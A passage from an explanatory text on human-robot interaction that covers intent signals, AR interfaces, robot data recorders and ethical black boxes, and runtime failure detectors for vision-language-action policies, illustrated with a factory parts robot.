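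Clearer motion can take longer. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person and a robot share control of the movement, and the robot exaggerates its path to show which goal it has inferred from the person's commands. Users put in 27% less effort, but the average task took 12% longer (11.13 seconds instead of 9.91). Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on who is watching, so the parts robot could use the direct path whenever nobody is near the bins.

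### Lights, projections, speech and screens

A robot can also announce its next action explicitly, which would help a manufacturer meet the EU's duty to communicate planned actions where it applies. Each kind of signal suits different information:

| Signal | Possible use on the parts robot | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Showing that a motionless arm may move again | People have to learn the code, and a failed lamp looks like no power |
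| Floor projection | Marking the next two metres of the route | Sunlight or a parked trolley can hide it |
| Speech | "Reaching into the right bin" | Machines drown it out, and people stop listening after the hundredth time |
| Screen | Listing the next two actions | People must be close enough to read it and look away from the arm |
| Augmented reality | Drawing the arm's path in the space it will pass through | Only people with a headset or phone can see it |

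Speech can also tell people what they should do. *CoRI* (2025) tested a new method for announcing a robot's movements near a person's body against silence and against a simple script that names the body part the robot is moving towards. Someone who hears "I'm moving towards your elbow" still has to decide whether to hold still or pull away. The researchers therefore asked separately whether participants understood the robot's overall intention, its motion and what they should do.

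*CoRI*'s questionnaire includes the statement "I felt confident predicting the robot's next action", which measures confidence rather than correct predictions. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) measured both separately. They showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot that signalled through its movement, lights, text or sound, and asked what it would do next, how confident they were and how much they trusted it. Some videos contained conflicting signals. A factory could test the parts robot similarly, for instance by having its lights indicate a left turn while its wheels begin to turn right.

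Comfort and trust are valuable, but they are different from being able to predict a robot's motion. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites studies in which legible motion improved perceived safety, comfort and trust. Dragan (2015) reports in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that predictable and legible motion improved both these kinds of ratings and task performance when people worked with a physical robot. If only the ratings improve, people may stand closer to a robot arm without being better able to predict where it will go.

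### Augmented reality and X-OOHRI

Augmented reality (AR) adds computer graphics to a person's view of their surroundings. It can show things that the robot's motion cannot, such as the position of a hidden tool. In *Using Augmented Reality to Enhance Worker Situational Awareness In Human Robot Interaction*, Sahin, Subramanian and Sahin asked people to predict where a robot's tool was when it entered their blind spot, and found that AR improved on conventional methods.

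There is weaker evidence for a phone app that shows a mobile robot's destination, route and safety zone. In NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot’s Eyes*, 58 people who watched augmented-reality scenes scored 86.5% on questions about the robot's goal, obstacles and safe places to stand. More than 96% said the app improved their understanding. The 86.5% doesn't show how much the app helped, because there are no scores from people who answered the same questions without it.

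*Explainable OOHRI* (Wang, Kari and Abtahi, 2026) describes X-OOHRI (explainable object-oriented human-robot interaction), which shows users what a robot can and cannot do before it tries. The user wears a headset and points at an object, such as a box on a shelf. If the robot can do something with the object, a white circle marks it and a menu lists the actions. To have the robot move the box, the user drags a life-size virtual copy of it to the new place.

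The software checks whether the robot can reach the object, grip it and lift it. If a check fails, the copy turns red and a label gives the reason, such as "Too high to reach". The user can then choose another object, clear an obstacle or accept a solution the system proposes, which it may first show in an animation. The robot starts only after the user confirms.

Fourteen people aged 18 to 25 tried the system in a study without a comparison group. They had to arrange for a blocked book to be moved, a bottle to be filled and a floor to be vacuumed, and to open a real door for a virtual vacuum cleaner. The study used no physical robot. Everyone completed the tasks and agreed that the system had helped them understand the robots' limitations. Nine recalled that the robot could not vacuum under objects, and seven recalled that it could not open a closed door. Four participants needed additional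 technical support.

Wang and colleagues tested a physical robot separately. It picked up and placed an object successfully in 16 of 20 attempts, with an average error of 4.5 cm. The graphics were about 7.5 cm out of place until somebody recalibrated them, which took 13 seconds. That would be accurate enough to show which of the two bins the parts robot will use, but not accurate enough for a worker to rely on when deciding where to put a hand.

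The labels also depend on the system's estimates of each object's properties. A vision-language model made these estimates from pictures, and the researchers checked them by hand for the study. The model could misjudge hidden properties such as the weight of an opaque bottle. In a factory, the system might label a heavy steel part as liftable because it looks like a plastic one.

### Cleaning robots at an airport

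Most people who meet a robot outside the laboratory have no headset or training and are on their way somewhere else. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two kinds of cleaning robot for six hours at a large European airport. They selected 40 episodes and transcribed 22 shorter clips to analyse how people and robots responded to each other from moment to moment.

In one clip, a robot stops directly in front of two pairs of travellers, who stop as well. After a few seconds they start to walk around it, but then the robot moves too, into the new path of a mother and child. The mother has to pull the child along to get past. The travellers had taken the stop as an invitation to go first, but the robot had not stopped to give way.

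In another clip, a robot heads for a gap in a café queue, and the people waiting step apart to let it through. The robot stays still, turns its steering wheel fully right and then left, and finally drives around the queue, where another person has to make room. Its first movement was clear enough for people to respond sensibly, but the robot then didn't go through the gap.

The researchers looked for revealing episodes, so the clips don't show how often such confusion occurs. The robots mostly avoided collisions, and the delays were short. The study did not test any intent signals. A light meaning "after you" might have helped the mother and child, if the robot had then waited for them to pass. In the queue, an arrow on the floor would have made the robot's route clearer, but the route itself was bad. It would be better for the robot to recognise a queue and go around it from the start.

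### When the robot abandons its announced plan

A wrong announcement can be worse than none. Suppose the parts robot projects an arrow along the left side of the aisle, so a worker steps to the right. A trolley then blocks the left side, the planner finds a new route, and the robot turns towards the worker. The arrow has put the worker in the robot's way, although the safety controller should still stop the robot in time.

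Engineers can reduce the risk of displaying a wrong path by showing only the robot's next movement. A projected arrow 2 m long will be wrong less often than one that reaches the robot's destination. When the plan changes, the robot should remove the old arrow, show the new one and pause briefly before it moves, which makes each change of route a little slower. The projector should use the planner's current output, because a separately programmed animation may keep showing a path that the robot has abandoned.

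Learned policies make it harder to announce movements far ahead. If a vision-language-action model (VLA) produces one second of arm positions at a time, the robot has no later positions to display, and it may replace some of the ones it has before reaching them. The robot can still announce "Reaching into the right bin" if a hand-written task layer has chosen the bin and the network controls only the reach. If the network also chooses the bin, the announcement is a guess about what the network will do.

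A purchaser can test a robot's announcements by checking how often it does what it announced. For example, the supplier could compare every announced route and bin with the actual ones over 500 deliveries, including some in which a tester blocks the aisle. This requires the robot to record what it displayed and when, along with what it did.

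## Recording what the robot sensed, decided and did

Suppose the parts robot arrives at the bench at two in the morning without a part, and the night operator sends it back for another. By the time the technician hears about it at eight, the robot has made more than a hundred further deliveries, somebody has refilled the bin, and a cleaner may have swept up the bracket. How much the technician can still learn about the failure depends mostly on what the robot recorded at the time.

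### What the record has to contain

To reconstruct an action, the technician has to connect what the robot measured with what it concluded, what it chose and what then happened. For the parts robot, that takes roughly the following (all its figures in this section are illustrative):

| What to record | Example | What the technician could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | Gap between the fingers: 0 mm | Whether the gripper closed on a part |
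| Estimated state | "Part held: yes" | Whether the software misread a correct measurement |
| Active task step | "Drive to bench" running | Which rule let the robot leave the store |
| Options considered | Three possible grasps, with scores | Whether a better grasp was available |
| Commands | Close the gripper | Whether the software asked for the right thing |
| Measured motion | Fingers moved from 60 mm to 0 mm | Whether the hardware did it |
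| Operator inputs | Stop, reset, manual mode | Whether a person moved the arm |
| Safety events | Protective stop, left side | Why the arm paused halfway |
| Versions | Behaviour tree, neural network, settings, calibration | Whether the robot ran the same software as today |
| Time | A time stamp on every entry | What happened first |

The options a robot considered are easy to leave out of the record, because the software usually discards them once it has chosen. A grasp planner may compare hundreds of candidates, but recording the best three and their scores will often be enough.

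*Autonomous mobile robot operations in production logistics* (Klein and Jeong, 2026) presents a record of this kind from a real transport robot that carried boxes of toy bricks around a laboratory in Stockholm. The record covers nine eight-hour shifts and links 1,382 jobs to 4,815 operations, 19,352 events from the software that assigned the work, and 140,386 observations of the robot's state. Each operation has its start and finish times, its outcome, the reason it ended and the number of retries. An investigator can therefore trace a late delivery from the original request to the moment the robot reported being stuck.

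The record also exposed a mistake in the researchers' own software. A tenth shift contained only 121 jobs, compared with 148 to 156 in the others, because the program had stopped requesting the removal of empty boxes after one removal job timed out.

Recording software versions is especially important when people can change the task while the robot is working, as they can in the humanoid robot system that Calvert (2026) describes in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*. One of the 20 desirable characteristics Calvert lists for such a system is the "ability to analyze in post" (after the run), which is separate from observability and debuggability. With an editable behaviour tree, this means saving the tree as it was during the run, because somebody may change it afterwards. The team turned to behaviour trees in 2020–2021, but Calvert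 dates the logging of behaviour data to 2024–2026.

If a neural network makes a decision, the record should also include its input and output. *Harness Robotic OS* (Yan, Heng and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that patrols a housing estate while a vision-language model checks its pictures for hazards such as blocked fire passages. The software labels each picture with the robot's position, the time and the mission, and keeps both the original picture and the model's response so that people can audit the finding. They need the saved response because running the model again later might give a different answer, particularly if somebody has updated it.

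### ROS recordings and log messages

On a robot that uses ROS, the recorder can be a node that subscribes to chosen topics and writes every message it receives to a file called a bag. A technician can play back the bag to see the laser scan, the arm and the camera picture as they were when recorded. An engineer can also run a new version of the robot's part detector on the recorded pictures to see whether it finds a part such as a bracket.

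Log messages are lines of text that programmers write into the code, such as "Grasp finished, gap 0 mm". Each has a severity level, from debug to fatal. They take up little space and are easy to search, but they cover only what a programmer thought worth mentioning. A technician would typically use them to find the right minute, then use the bag to see what the sensors measured during that minute.

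A bag may not contain every message the nodes publish, because ROS can send sensor data on a "best effort" basis, without resending lost messages. The recorder may therefore miss a reading that the grasping node received. Settings that a node read from a file at startup may also be missing, so the engineer should save those files with the bag.

### Clocks that disagree

The camera, the arm and the main computer may each have their own clock. A clock that is wrong by 20 parts per million gains or loses about 1.7 seconds a day. If the camera's and arm's clocks differ by 0.2 seconds while the arm is moving at 0.5 m/s, the technician will match each picture with an arm position that is 10 cm off. The technician may also get the order of events wrong, and conclude that the part slipped before the arm jerked when the jerk actually shook it loose.

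Computers can synchronise their clocks over a network, usually to within a few milliseconds with the common Network Time Protocol and much more closely with the Precision Time Protocol and suitable hardware. Each entry also needs the time the measurement was taken, because a picture may take longer to reach the recorder than a joint angle does. Klein and Jeong converted their time stamps to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) so that no hour repeats when the clocks go back.

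Numbering the entries helps when a time stamp is wrong. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) includes a sample log in which a user tells a robot to halt and later to run again. Both commands are stamped 08:40:27.100, although "Run" comes between entries from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. This is probably a copying error, but if the log were sorted by time, the two commands would appear simultaneous. The entry numbers preserve their real order.

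### How large is an hour of records?

Suppose the parts robot records 12 channels: the position and motor current of five arm joints, the gap between the fingers and the gripping force. If each reading takes 8 bytes and the robot takes 1,000 readings a second, the record grows by

12 × 8 × 1,000 = 96,000 bytes per second, or about 346 MB per hour

Video takes far more space. In *The Robot Data Factory*, Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues (2026) calculate that uncompressed 1920 × 1080 video at 30 frames per second produces 186.6 MB per second. They assume that encoding cuts this by a factor of about 68, to 2.74 MB per second. At that rate, one camera produces 9.9 GB per hour, nearly 29 times as much as all 12 channels together.

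The robot in their storage plan has seven image streams, a 3D laser scanner and a hand with touch sensors. Recording around the clock, it would keep 3.32 TB a day. The aim is to collect data for training neural networks, so the plan includes a lot that a technician wouldn't need. The parts robot could manage with much less:

| Data | Per hour | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Task steps, operator inputs, safety events, versions | Under 1 MB | Keep for years |
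| Estimated position and its likely error, 50 times a second | 9 MB | Keep for months |
| Joints and gripper, 1,000 times a second | 346 MB | Keep in full for 10 minutes, then thin |
| Laser scans, 20 times a second | 288 MB | Keep for 10 minutes |
| Encoded video from the arm camera | 9.9 GB | Keep for 10 minutes, plus one picture of each grasp for a few days |
| Uncompressed video | 672 GB | Discard at once |

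The simplest way to reduce the joint and gripper data is to keep every hundredth reading, but this can remove evidence of brief events. If a slipping part disturbs the gripping force for 20 milliseconds, readings 100 milliseconds apart will include the disturbance only one time in five. A better method is to store the lowest, highest and average value for each tenth of a second, which still shows the disturbance and reduces the 346 MB to about 10 MB.

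The robot can also discard data that software can reproduce exactly. Haddadin and colleagues don't keep the 3D points computed from their depth images, because anyone with the images and the camera's calibration can compute them again. They keep the depth images, since a later calculation might use a different calibration or algorithm. For the same reason, the parts robot should save the part position it used for the grasp, even if it also saves the picture.

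### Keeping the minutes before an event

A ring buffer has a fixed size, and the recorder overwrites the oldest entries when the buffer is full. For the parts robot, ten minutes of everything except the uncompressed video takes about 1.75 GB. When something goes wrong, the robot copies the buffer to permanent storage and records for another two minutes to capture what people did next. With five such events in a 16-hour day, it would store about 10 GB of detailed data instead of the full day's 168 GB.

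Deciding what should trigger the copy is harder. A protective stop, an emergency stop and a failed behaviour tree are obvious triggers, but none of them will occur if the software wrongly registers the part as delivered. The operator therefore needs a "save the last ten minutes" button, and has to know that the evidence will soon be lost if they send the robot back to the store without pressing it.

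The right recording length depends on how quickly problems develop. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) report in *Robot Accident Investigation* that aircraft recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data, and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. Ten minutes covers about three of the parts robot's deliveries, enough to show where it dropped a bracket. It won't show a lens getting dustier over a month, but the saved pictures and a count of failed grasps might. The buffer also has to survive a power cut, so it can't be stored only in the computer's working memory.

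### Why a recorded command does not prove an effect

In *An Open-Source da Vinci X/Xi Instrument Module for Laparoscopic Surgery Research*, McDonough, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a device that lets an ordinary robot arm use surgical instruments, including some that cut or seal tissue with an electric current. A circuit board sits between the surgeon's foot pedals and the generator that supplies the current. When a pedal or the software requests current, the board signals a relay to close and logs the source of the request.

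The log shows what the board commanded, but not whether the relay closed or any current reached the tissue, because the board measures neither. The researchers describe a case where this matters. If someone holds down one pedal and then presses a second, their generator continues in the first mode only. If the person then releases only the first pedal, the generator reports a fault and supplies nothing until both pedals are up. Meanwhile, the log could show the second mode as switched on.

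Similarly, a "close gripper" entry in the parts robot's log doesn't prove that the fingers moved, so the robot also has to record the gap and the force. In Klein and Jeong's data, the robot waited at each station for a time chosen by a program, so a completed stop doesn't prove that anybody loaded a box.

### Recording that something is missing

In a bench test, the surgical device recorded all 12 on and off events from six pedal presses, but a device that loses up to 22% of its events could still record all 12 at least one time in twenty.

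When the board detects that it has failed to queue or send an event, it counts the loss and later sends a "baseline" event that gives its state at that moment. Without the baseline, someone reading a log with a missing "off" event would think the current had stayed on. The baseline corrects this, but the reader still won't know exactly when the current went off, because the board does not resend the missing event.

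The board also reports its firmware version and an identifier for each start-up. If the count of lost events returns to zero, the reader can check the identifier to see whether the board has restarted. McDonough and colleagues warn that these checks can't detect every loss in the recording chain.

Klein and Jeong checked their robot's state once a second but saved it only if a value had changed, which roughly halved the number of entries. However, a 40-second gap in such a log could mean either that the robot was standing still or that the recorder had failed. A regular "heartbeat" entry, which shows that the robot is switched on and working, lets the technician tell the difference.

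### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They argued that investigators need one to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public is unlikely to trust robots without this transparency. The name reflects the view that it would be unethical not to have one. Winfield and colleagues later pointed out that without a recorder and an established procedure, an injured person's family may have to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill.

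The 2022 draft standard specifies a recorder for social robots, which are designed to interact with people. The recorder is a ring buffer that stores sensor readings, motor commands and positions, user commands, the robot's decisions and, if possible, the reasons for them. Each entry has both the recorder's time and the robot's time, in case their clocks differ. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would break this rule if it consulted its recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?"

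The draft is weaker than the proposal in one important way. It requires only housekeeping data, such as times and checksums, and makes everything else in the robot's entries optional, including its decisions. A recorder could therefore comply and still be almost useless to an investigator. The suggested recording rates are also low, at once every two seconds for motors and short-range sensors and once every ten seconds for pictures. At those rates, a recorder might store no picture of the parts robot's grasp, which takes three seconds in total.

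RoboTIPS, the project behind the draft standard, had already built and tested recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

### Staging an accident

The researchers first worked through an imaginary investigation on paper. An older woman called Rose falls in her kitchen, and her home robot fails to raise the alarm. The recorder shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub and that its sensors were producing faulty data, but not why the sensors were faulty. The investigators learn the likely cause from the cleaner, who had been wiping the robot with disinfectant.

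Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021), in *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, then took 22 people through a version of this story in online interviews. Each played a neighbour who finds Rose on the floor, and later had to recall the scene. The interviews tested a way of studying witnesses, but involved no real robot or recorder data.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a more realistic test that followed in February 2024. Volunteers acted out an accident with a real exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer lift things. In the scenario, Paul, a warehouse worker wearing the exoskeleton, gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores advice to take a break and continues working without a supervisor. A box then falls on his face, and a colleague finds him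 unconscious.

Two volunteer investigators arrived after the performance, knowing only what type of robot was involved. The leader, Carl Macrae, was an experienced accident researcher who had co-written the 2020 paper on robot accidents. They inspected the scene, interviewed six people and then examined the recorder's data. The recorder was designed to store 12 values a second: six from the muscle sensors and the decisions based on them, and six for the position, torque and temperature of the two elbows. The muscle-sensor data were missing because of an unplanned fault that day.

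The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The data showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that he hadn't, but without the muscle data they had low confidence in this. A half-second shove could also fall between two readings, and one made from the shoulder might hardly move the elbows. The scenario doesn't specify whether Paul pushed Mike, so nobody can check whether the investigators were right.

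The investigators were highly confident that the exoskeleton had lost power in the second accident, because all the recorded values dropped to zero when Paul fell. They were right, as the organisers had disconnected it on purpose. The paper calls the evidence "clear and unambiguous", but also says that a row of zeros could mean a fault in the recorder, and recommends a heartbeat signal for that reason. The conclusion was more secure because Paul said the exoskeleton had stopped responding and the paramedic had found it too stiff to move.

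Afterwards, the investigators thought they should have looked at the data before the interviews, to ask more specific questions. They also saw a risk in this, since a log can be persuasive even though it records only part of what happened. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues likewise say in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* that investigators should not treat the robot's account as neutral, and should consider it alongside evidence from human witnesses and experts.

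### Privacy, cost, secrecy and tampering

A recorder can also be used to watch people at work. The draft standard has fields for pictures and sound, and an exoskeleton's muscle sensors collect data about the wearer's body. A ring buffer helps because it soon erases most of this data, and the parts robot does not need a microphone. But an employer could still use the recorded operator inputs to count how often each person stopped the robot.

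Winfield and colleagues explain that aviation deals with this problem by allowing information collected in major accident investigations to be used only to improve safety, not to punish people or pursue legal claims, so staff can speak more openly. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the 2017 proposal, under which the recorder would also help establish accountability and responsibility. A factory should decide who may use the data, and for what, before the first accident.

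Cost is a weaker objection for the parts robot, because a 1.75 GB buffer needs little hardware. Interpreting the data may be harder than storing it. The exoskeleton investigators struggled to interpret theirs and asked for software to plot or replay it. A crash-proof recorder could be too expensive for a cheap toy. The draft also permits a software module inside the robot's existing controller, which would be cheaper but might not survive an accident that destroys the robot.

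Manufacturers may fear that detailed logs will reveal trade secrets, such as how their planner scores grasps. To address this, the draft lets each manufacturer choose its own decision codes. However, an investigator who finds code 0020 with no reason attached will need the manufacturer's help to understand it. The manufacturer could deposit the list of codes with an independent body, which would release it to investigators under a duty of confidentiality. Investigators could then learn what the robot decided without seeing its source code.

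Protection against tampering is poor in the draft. Each entry has a checksum, which can reveal accidental damage, but anyone who alters an entry on purpose can easily calculate a new one. A stronger method links the entries with a cryptographic hash function *H*, which turns any data into a short code that is practically impossible to forge:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

Each code depends on the one before it, so changing an old entry changes all the later codes. If the robot sends its latest code every minute to a computer that neither the manufacturer nor the owner controls, an investigator can detect a change to any entry covered by those codes. The ring buffer only has to keep the code of the last entry it overwrote for the investigator to check the remaining entries. The codes would still match if the software had wrongly recorded "part held" at two in the morning, because they only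 reveal changes made after an entry is written.

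## Detecting a failure while the robot is running

The parts robot wrongly recorded "part held" at two in the morning, and the technician found the mistake in its log at eight. A runtime monitor could have stopped the robot before it left the store. This is a program that checks the robot as it works and raises an alarm when something breaks a rule or crosses a threshold.

### Rules that a person can read

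The simplest monitors compare measurements with numbers that an engineer has chosen. The parts robot could have these (all its figures in this section are illustrative):

| Kind of rule | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | The elbow motor draws less than 4 A | The arm pushes against the bin | The arm moves freely to the wrong place |
| Timeout | "Drive to store" takes at most 40 seconds | A trolley blocks the aisle | The robot arrives on time at the wrong shelf |
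| Effect check | Half a second after the gripper closes, the gap is 11 to 13 mm | The gripper misses the part | The gripper holds a different part of the same width |
| Order in time | "Drive to bench" starts only if the effect check has passed since the gripper last opened | A faulty task layer skips the check | The check itself is wrong |

The effect check matters most for the empty gripper, and does the same job as "Part held?" in the behaviour tree.

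Rules about the order of events often need a deadline so that a monitor can detect when they are broken. One rule for Ingrand's drone was that it must eventually try to land. A monitor could never report that the drone had broken this rule, because the drone might still try later. If the rule required an attempt within two ticks, the monitor could report a violation on the third.

Time limits are a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. If the drive normally takes 20 seconds, a timeout of 22 seconds will raise an alarm whenever somebody crosses the aisle, while a timeout of five minutes will hold up work at the bench if the robot gets stuck. A bump in the floor may disturb the gap reading for a few milliseconds, so the monitor should wait until the reading has been out of range for, say, 50 milliseconds before raising an alarm.

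An alarm from such a rule is easy to read because it gives the technician both the measurement and the rule, as in "Gap 0 mm after grasp, expected 11 to 13 mm". But somebody has to think of every rule in advance. If a vision-language-action model (VLA) gets the instruction "tidy the bench", nobody has written down what gap to expect for each object it might pick up.

Some warning signs don't depend on the task. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) found that failing VLAs tend to repeat the same useless attempt, freeze, or make large movements that achieve nothing. Software can measure how large the movements are and how far two consecutive action chunks disagree where they overlap. But a detector trained only on these measurements was unreliable. Its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, was about 76% with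 one VLA and only 36% with another. Guessing gives 50%, so the detector usually gave the second VLA's successful runs higher failure scores than its failed runs. This is probably because the second VLA often failed by steadily repeating the same grasp, and the detector scored calm, consistent motion as normal.

### SAFE

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) detected failures from the internal activations of a vision-language-action model (VLA), the numbers its network computes while turning images into motions. They first ran the VLA on several tasks and labelled each run a success or a failure. At every step, they combined the activations from the network's last layer into a single list of numbers. They then trained a second, very small network to turn this list into a failure score, high for failed runs and low for successful ones. One version of SAFE adds up the scores as the run goes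 on, and another has a memory of earlier steps. On a new run, SAFE raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The calculation takes less than a millisecond per step.

A plot of the activations gave some reason to hope that this would work on tasks SAFE wasn't trained on. Failed runs from different tasks ended up in the same region, which the researchers call the "failure zone". One run entered it when the robot dropped a pot.

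The researchers tested SAFE with three VLAs in two simulators, each time leaving some tasks out of the training. The version of SAFE that adds up scores had an average AUROC of 81% on familiar tasks and 78% on unseen ones, where the best rival method averaged 74%. Its AUROC on unseen tasks ranged from 73% to 85% across the four combinations of VLA and simulator. In two of these, a method that has the VLA generate ten possible actions at every step did slightly better, but it slows the robot down. The researchers also collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks with a real Franka arm, and the same version of SAFE again did best.

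In some of the simulated failures, the arm misses an object and goes on to "place" it anyway, which is the parts robot's problem, and SAFE raises an alarm. The AUROC doesn't measure how early the alarm comes, though, because it uses the highest score in the whole run. An alarm in the last second counts as much as one during the grasp. Failed runs also tend to last longer, and a score that adds up over time may partly reflect the length of the run.

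### FIPER

SAFE needs examples of failure, and collecting them can mean letting a robot drop or hit things. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, which learns from successful runs alone. FIPER raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and the learned policy's choice of action is also uncertain.

To measure unfamiliarity, FIPER passes the policy's internal summary of the camera images to two networks. One has random weights that never change. The other is trained to copy the first network's output, using only images from successful runs. It copies less accurately when the images are unlike those, so FIPER uses the difference between the two outputs as the unfamiliarity score.

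To measure indecision, FIPER asks the policy for many action chunks from the same image and compares where they would take the gripper. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the positions are far apart on average, but the policy has two clear options. FIPER therefore sorts the positions into bins and calculates their entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of positions in each bin. Positions spread evenly over two bins give 0.69, and over 16 bins they give 2.77, however far apart the bins are.

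Either signal often appears alone when the robot isn't about to fail. A new tray looks unfamiliar but may be no harder to use, and a bin with two identical brackets lets the policy choose either one. FIPER therefore adds up each score over the last few steps and warns of a failure only when both totals are too high.

The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks with blocks and other shapes, and on two real tasks, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. They caused failures by changing conditions such as the size of the blocks or the way the rope lay. FIPER caught 91% of the failures but also flagged 35% of the successful runs. When either signal alone was enough to trigger an alarm, it caught nearly every failure but flagged 95% of the successful runs. The researchers chose the settings that worked best on these same tests, so results elsewhere may be worse.

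FIPER's tests used a separate policy for each task, so they don't show how it performs on unseen tasks. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared FIPER with SAFE on the same recordings of a real robot controlled by VLAs, again on familiar tasks. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. SAFE did better at folding cloth (69% to 51%) and stacking plates (89% to 76%), while FIPER did better at picking up cubes (80% to 68%). FIPER took 225 milliseconds per check, including the VLA's own computation, because it samples so many actions. SAFE took 67 milliseconds, almost the same as the VLA alone.

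### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the alarm threshold so that false alarms stay within a chosen allowance. Suppose engineers record 99 successful deliveries, note the highest failure score in each, and sort these peak scores from smallest to largest. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, the threshold is the 95th smallest peak score. With *n* runs and an allowance of *α*, its position in the list is

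*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

The brackets mean "round up". *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) applies this rule to 50 runs, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score.

The rule works for any kind of score. If the next successful delivery happens under the same conditions as the first 99, its peak score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. With fewer than 19 recorded runs, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list of scores, so an allowance of 5% is impossible.

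The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have recorded. For any one set, the true rate will usually lie between about 2% and 9%. The rate is per whole run, so a parts robot that makes 20 deliveries an hour will average about one false alarm an hour.

The guarantee covers only successful runs. It does not ensure that the detector catches any failures, and even a detector that produced random numbers would satisfy it.

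SAFE uses a version in which the threshold changes during the run, because a score that is normal while the gripper closes may indicate a problem during the drive. Römer and colleagues tried several kinds of threshold, and the guarantee does not cover the one that produced FIPER's 91%. With a threshold that the guarantee does cover, FIPER flagged 16% of the successful runs instead of 35%, but caught only 72% of the failures.

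### When new runs differ from the old ones

This assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones. If somebody hangs a brighter lamp over the bin, every score may rise, including those of good deliveries, and a threshold set at the 95th smallest of the old scores would then no longer give a predictable rate of false alarms.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, measured in simulation how often an ordinary conformal threshold keeps false alarms within the target. They repeated the training and testing 14 times with different unseen tasks. The threshold met the target in 57% to 71% of the repetitions on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% on unseen ones. The result on familiar tasks is less bad than it looks, because a false-alarm rate that is right on average will often be slightly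 too high in a single repetition, but on unseen tasks the threshold did fail.

Their own method, VLA-TuG, sets one target for false alarms and another for failures caught in time. If the recorded runs can't support both targets with 90% confidence, it gives no threshold. For most targets, this happened in four to seven of the 14 repetitions. An engineer would rather have no threshold than one that doesn't work, but the thresholds it did give met the false-alarm target on unseen tasks in only 40% to 86% of cases, even though the targets allowed false alarms in 10% to 50% of successful runs.

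Another approach is to record runs under changed conditions from the start. For *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added clutter and distracting objects to the scene and reworded the instructions, then used these runs to train a detector like SAFE and set its threshold. They measured the F1 score, which is high only if the detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are real. On a real arm, the extra runs raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81 with one VLA and from 0.41 to 0.54 with another. However, more than half of the test runs failed, so a detector that flagged every run would have scored 0.77 with the first VLA and 0.73 with the second. With the second VLA, the trained detector scored lower than that both with and without the extra runs.

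Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and that detection may still worsen under changes they didn't include. For the parts robot, the recorded runs should at least include low winter sun, a slightly dusty lens and a bin that somebody has nudged.

Lee and Har's detector needs no training of its own. It makes four copies of the VLA with small random changes to their weights, then compares their proposed actions with the original's. Where the VLA has firmly learned what to do, these changes should make little difference, so strong disagreement is a warning. Over 6,000 simulated runs with altered positions, scenes or objects, the detector had an average AUROC of 87%, compared with 81% for sampling several actions from the unchanged VLA.

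The detector did worst on a set of tasks with moved objects, where its AUROC was 64% and the VLA succeeded in only 21% of runs. This may be partly because copies of the same network can agree on the wrong place. In a different set, the VLA picked up a bowl correctly but put it down where the plate had been during training, and the detector raised an alarm before the task failed.

### Finding the moment when a failure starts

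SAFE's training labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including those where the robot drove to the store and found the bin without trouble. The detector therefore learns that some normal steps are bad, which makes it harder to tell when things went wrong.

Ma and colleagues had people mark the moment of failure in the few runs the detector was least certain about. For one VLA, this improved the AUROC for individual moments on unseen simulated tasks from 77% with SAFE to 91%. It brought no improvement for another VLA, perhaps because that VLA outputs one action at a time, so there are no overlapping chunks to compare.

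In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a failure detector without marking when each failure starts. Their training requires the detector's highest score in a failed run to exceed its highest score in a successful one. It then treats the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. On a real arm, the detector reached a balanced accuracy of 91% on unseen tasks with cubes and 97% on unseen kitchen tasks, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE. These figures are for thresholds that allow false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful runs.

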